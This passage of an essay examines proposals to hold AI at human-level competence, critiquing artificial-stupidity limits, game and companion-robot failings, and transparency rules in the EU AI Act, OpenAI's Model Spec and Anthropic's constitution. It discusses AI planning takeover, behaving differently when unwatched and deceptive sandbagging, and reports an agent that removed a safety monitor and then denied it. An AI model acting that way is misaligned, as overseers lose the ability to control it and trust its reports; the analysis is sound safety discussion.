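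Language models have since shown that this cap would be a poor way to hold a system at human level. A model with four billion parameters, the size Arora and colleagues trained, takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It would be within the limit, yet it could solve some competition problems that most adults couldn't. The cap would also rule out many larger and more useful models. Limiting storage doesn't control which tasks a system can do, so a model under the cap could still be very jagged.

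The other limits are human biases. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things will take, is meant to keep the system from successfully planning a takeover. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave just as well when unsupervised. Status quo bias would make it prefer to leave things as they are.

People have all these biases and still plan wars and commit crimes when they think nobody is looking. Several of the biases could work against safety. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that confirmation bias would strengthen the system's belief that it should help people, but the bias would strengthen a harmful belief just as well. Deference to authority is useful only if the authority is good. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that some of the biases can lead to irrational behaviour and say designers should add them with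 caution.

They also argue that a system with human-level intelligence couldn't manipulate people into removing its limits. This seems too optimistic, since con artists manipulate people with only human intelligence.

The paper acknowledges several limitations. The design assumes that developers will first reach general intelligence by imitating the brain with neural networks. Preventing a system from improving itself may be very hard, and might conflict with keeping it open to correction. A system under such tight limits might not be generally intelligent. The method also would not show how to build a safe superintelligence.

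None of this makes artificial stupidity deceptive. A developer could publish every limit, and a user who believed the system was no more capable than a person would be right. The proposal is weak because the limits might not work, or might remove most of the reason for building the system. If a particular ability is dangerous, developers can address it more precisely by removing or openly withholding that ability than by making the whole system humanlike.

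### Human failings in games, art and companion robots

In some settings, people want a machine to hide its abilities. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Lars Liden, who advises game designers to make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that the player can see where the attack is coming from. He also suggests surrounding the player with dozens of enemies but letting only two attack effectively at a time, so that the player feels powerful. Most players know the program could easily win and have chosen the illusion, and nobody relies on a game enemy's bad aim when making decisions outside the game.

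Akdag Salah (2021), in *AI Bugs and Failures*, extends this idea to art and to social robotics, the design of robots that act as companions or helpers. Self-driving cars and weapons should be explainable and fail-proof, but Akdag Salah argues that a machine in art or social robotics may do better if it deliberately bluffs, jokes, hesitates or behaves unreliably. The chapter connects the case for such failings with a deep-rooted fear of the machine as "the other", which appears in popular stories about intelligent machines.

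The argument is convincing for art. An audience watching an improvising robot doesn't need to know what it will do next, and a surprising mistake may be the best part of the performance. But Akdag Salah values human traits partly because they are unpredictable, while supporters of a humanlike competence profile want human failings because people can anticipate them.

Companion robots are harder to judge because people may enjoy one as a character and also depend on it. A robot that pretends to forget the rules of a card game may be good company for an elderly person. If it also seems forgetful about medicine, its owner can't tell whether this is part of the act. The designer could limit the failings to play and make the robot as reliable as possible at everything else. Even then, its owner might ignore a correct reminder about medicine because the robot had seemed forgetful at cards.

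### What the rules cover

The best-established transparency rules concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The British Principles of Robotics, a non-binding set of rules drawn up by a group of experts in 2010, say that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A companion robot that faked forgetfulness could satisfy the transparency rule if its owner knew it was a robot. The rule against exploitation might still apply if, for example, the robot pretended to be helpless so that a lonely person would keep paying for it.

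Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty concerns only the system's identity as an AI, so a chatbot that discloses this but conceals many of its abilities still complies with this duty.

A humanlike profile could still make it harder for the provider to rely on the exemption. Turing's interrogator could have used arithmetic to expose the machine, and people may likewise recognize a chatbot by its strange mistakes or its speed at difficult tasks. The more closely its abilities and failures resemble a person's, the less obvious it is that the user is talking to a machine.

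The Act addresses competence elsewhere, by requiring information about the accuracy and limitations of high-risk systems. That information is for the organizations that deploy the systems, and most everyday uses of a chatbot are not classed as high-risk.

Developers' own rules go further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announces a version organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model would break this rule if it denied knowing an answer it knew and, on a natural reading, if it deliberately gave a weak answer and presented it as its best. The rule wouldn't stop OpenAI from training a model that really had human limits.

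OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, which describes how they should behave (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before updating the Spec, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic's constitution asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. The constitution rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open about not helping.

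The company that wrote this rule nevertheless put hidden limits on Fable 5. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that this was possible because the constitution describes how Anthropic trains the model to behave, while the limits came from a separate program that monitored requests and triggered changes to the model's behaviour. Forethought warns that a company could use the same method to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, or for members of one political party, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

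Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and publish a "system spec" covering everything between the user's question and the answer. A company that sold a model with humanlike limits could commit in its spec not to conceal any abilities, either in the model or in the software around it. Employees who discovered a breach would then have a clear reason to report it.
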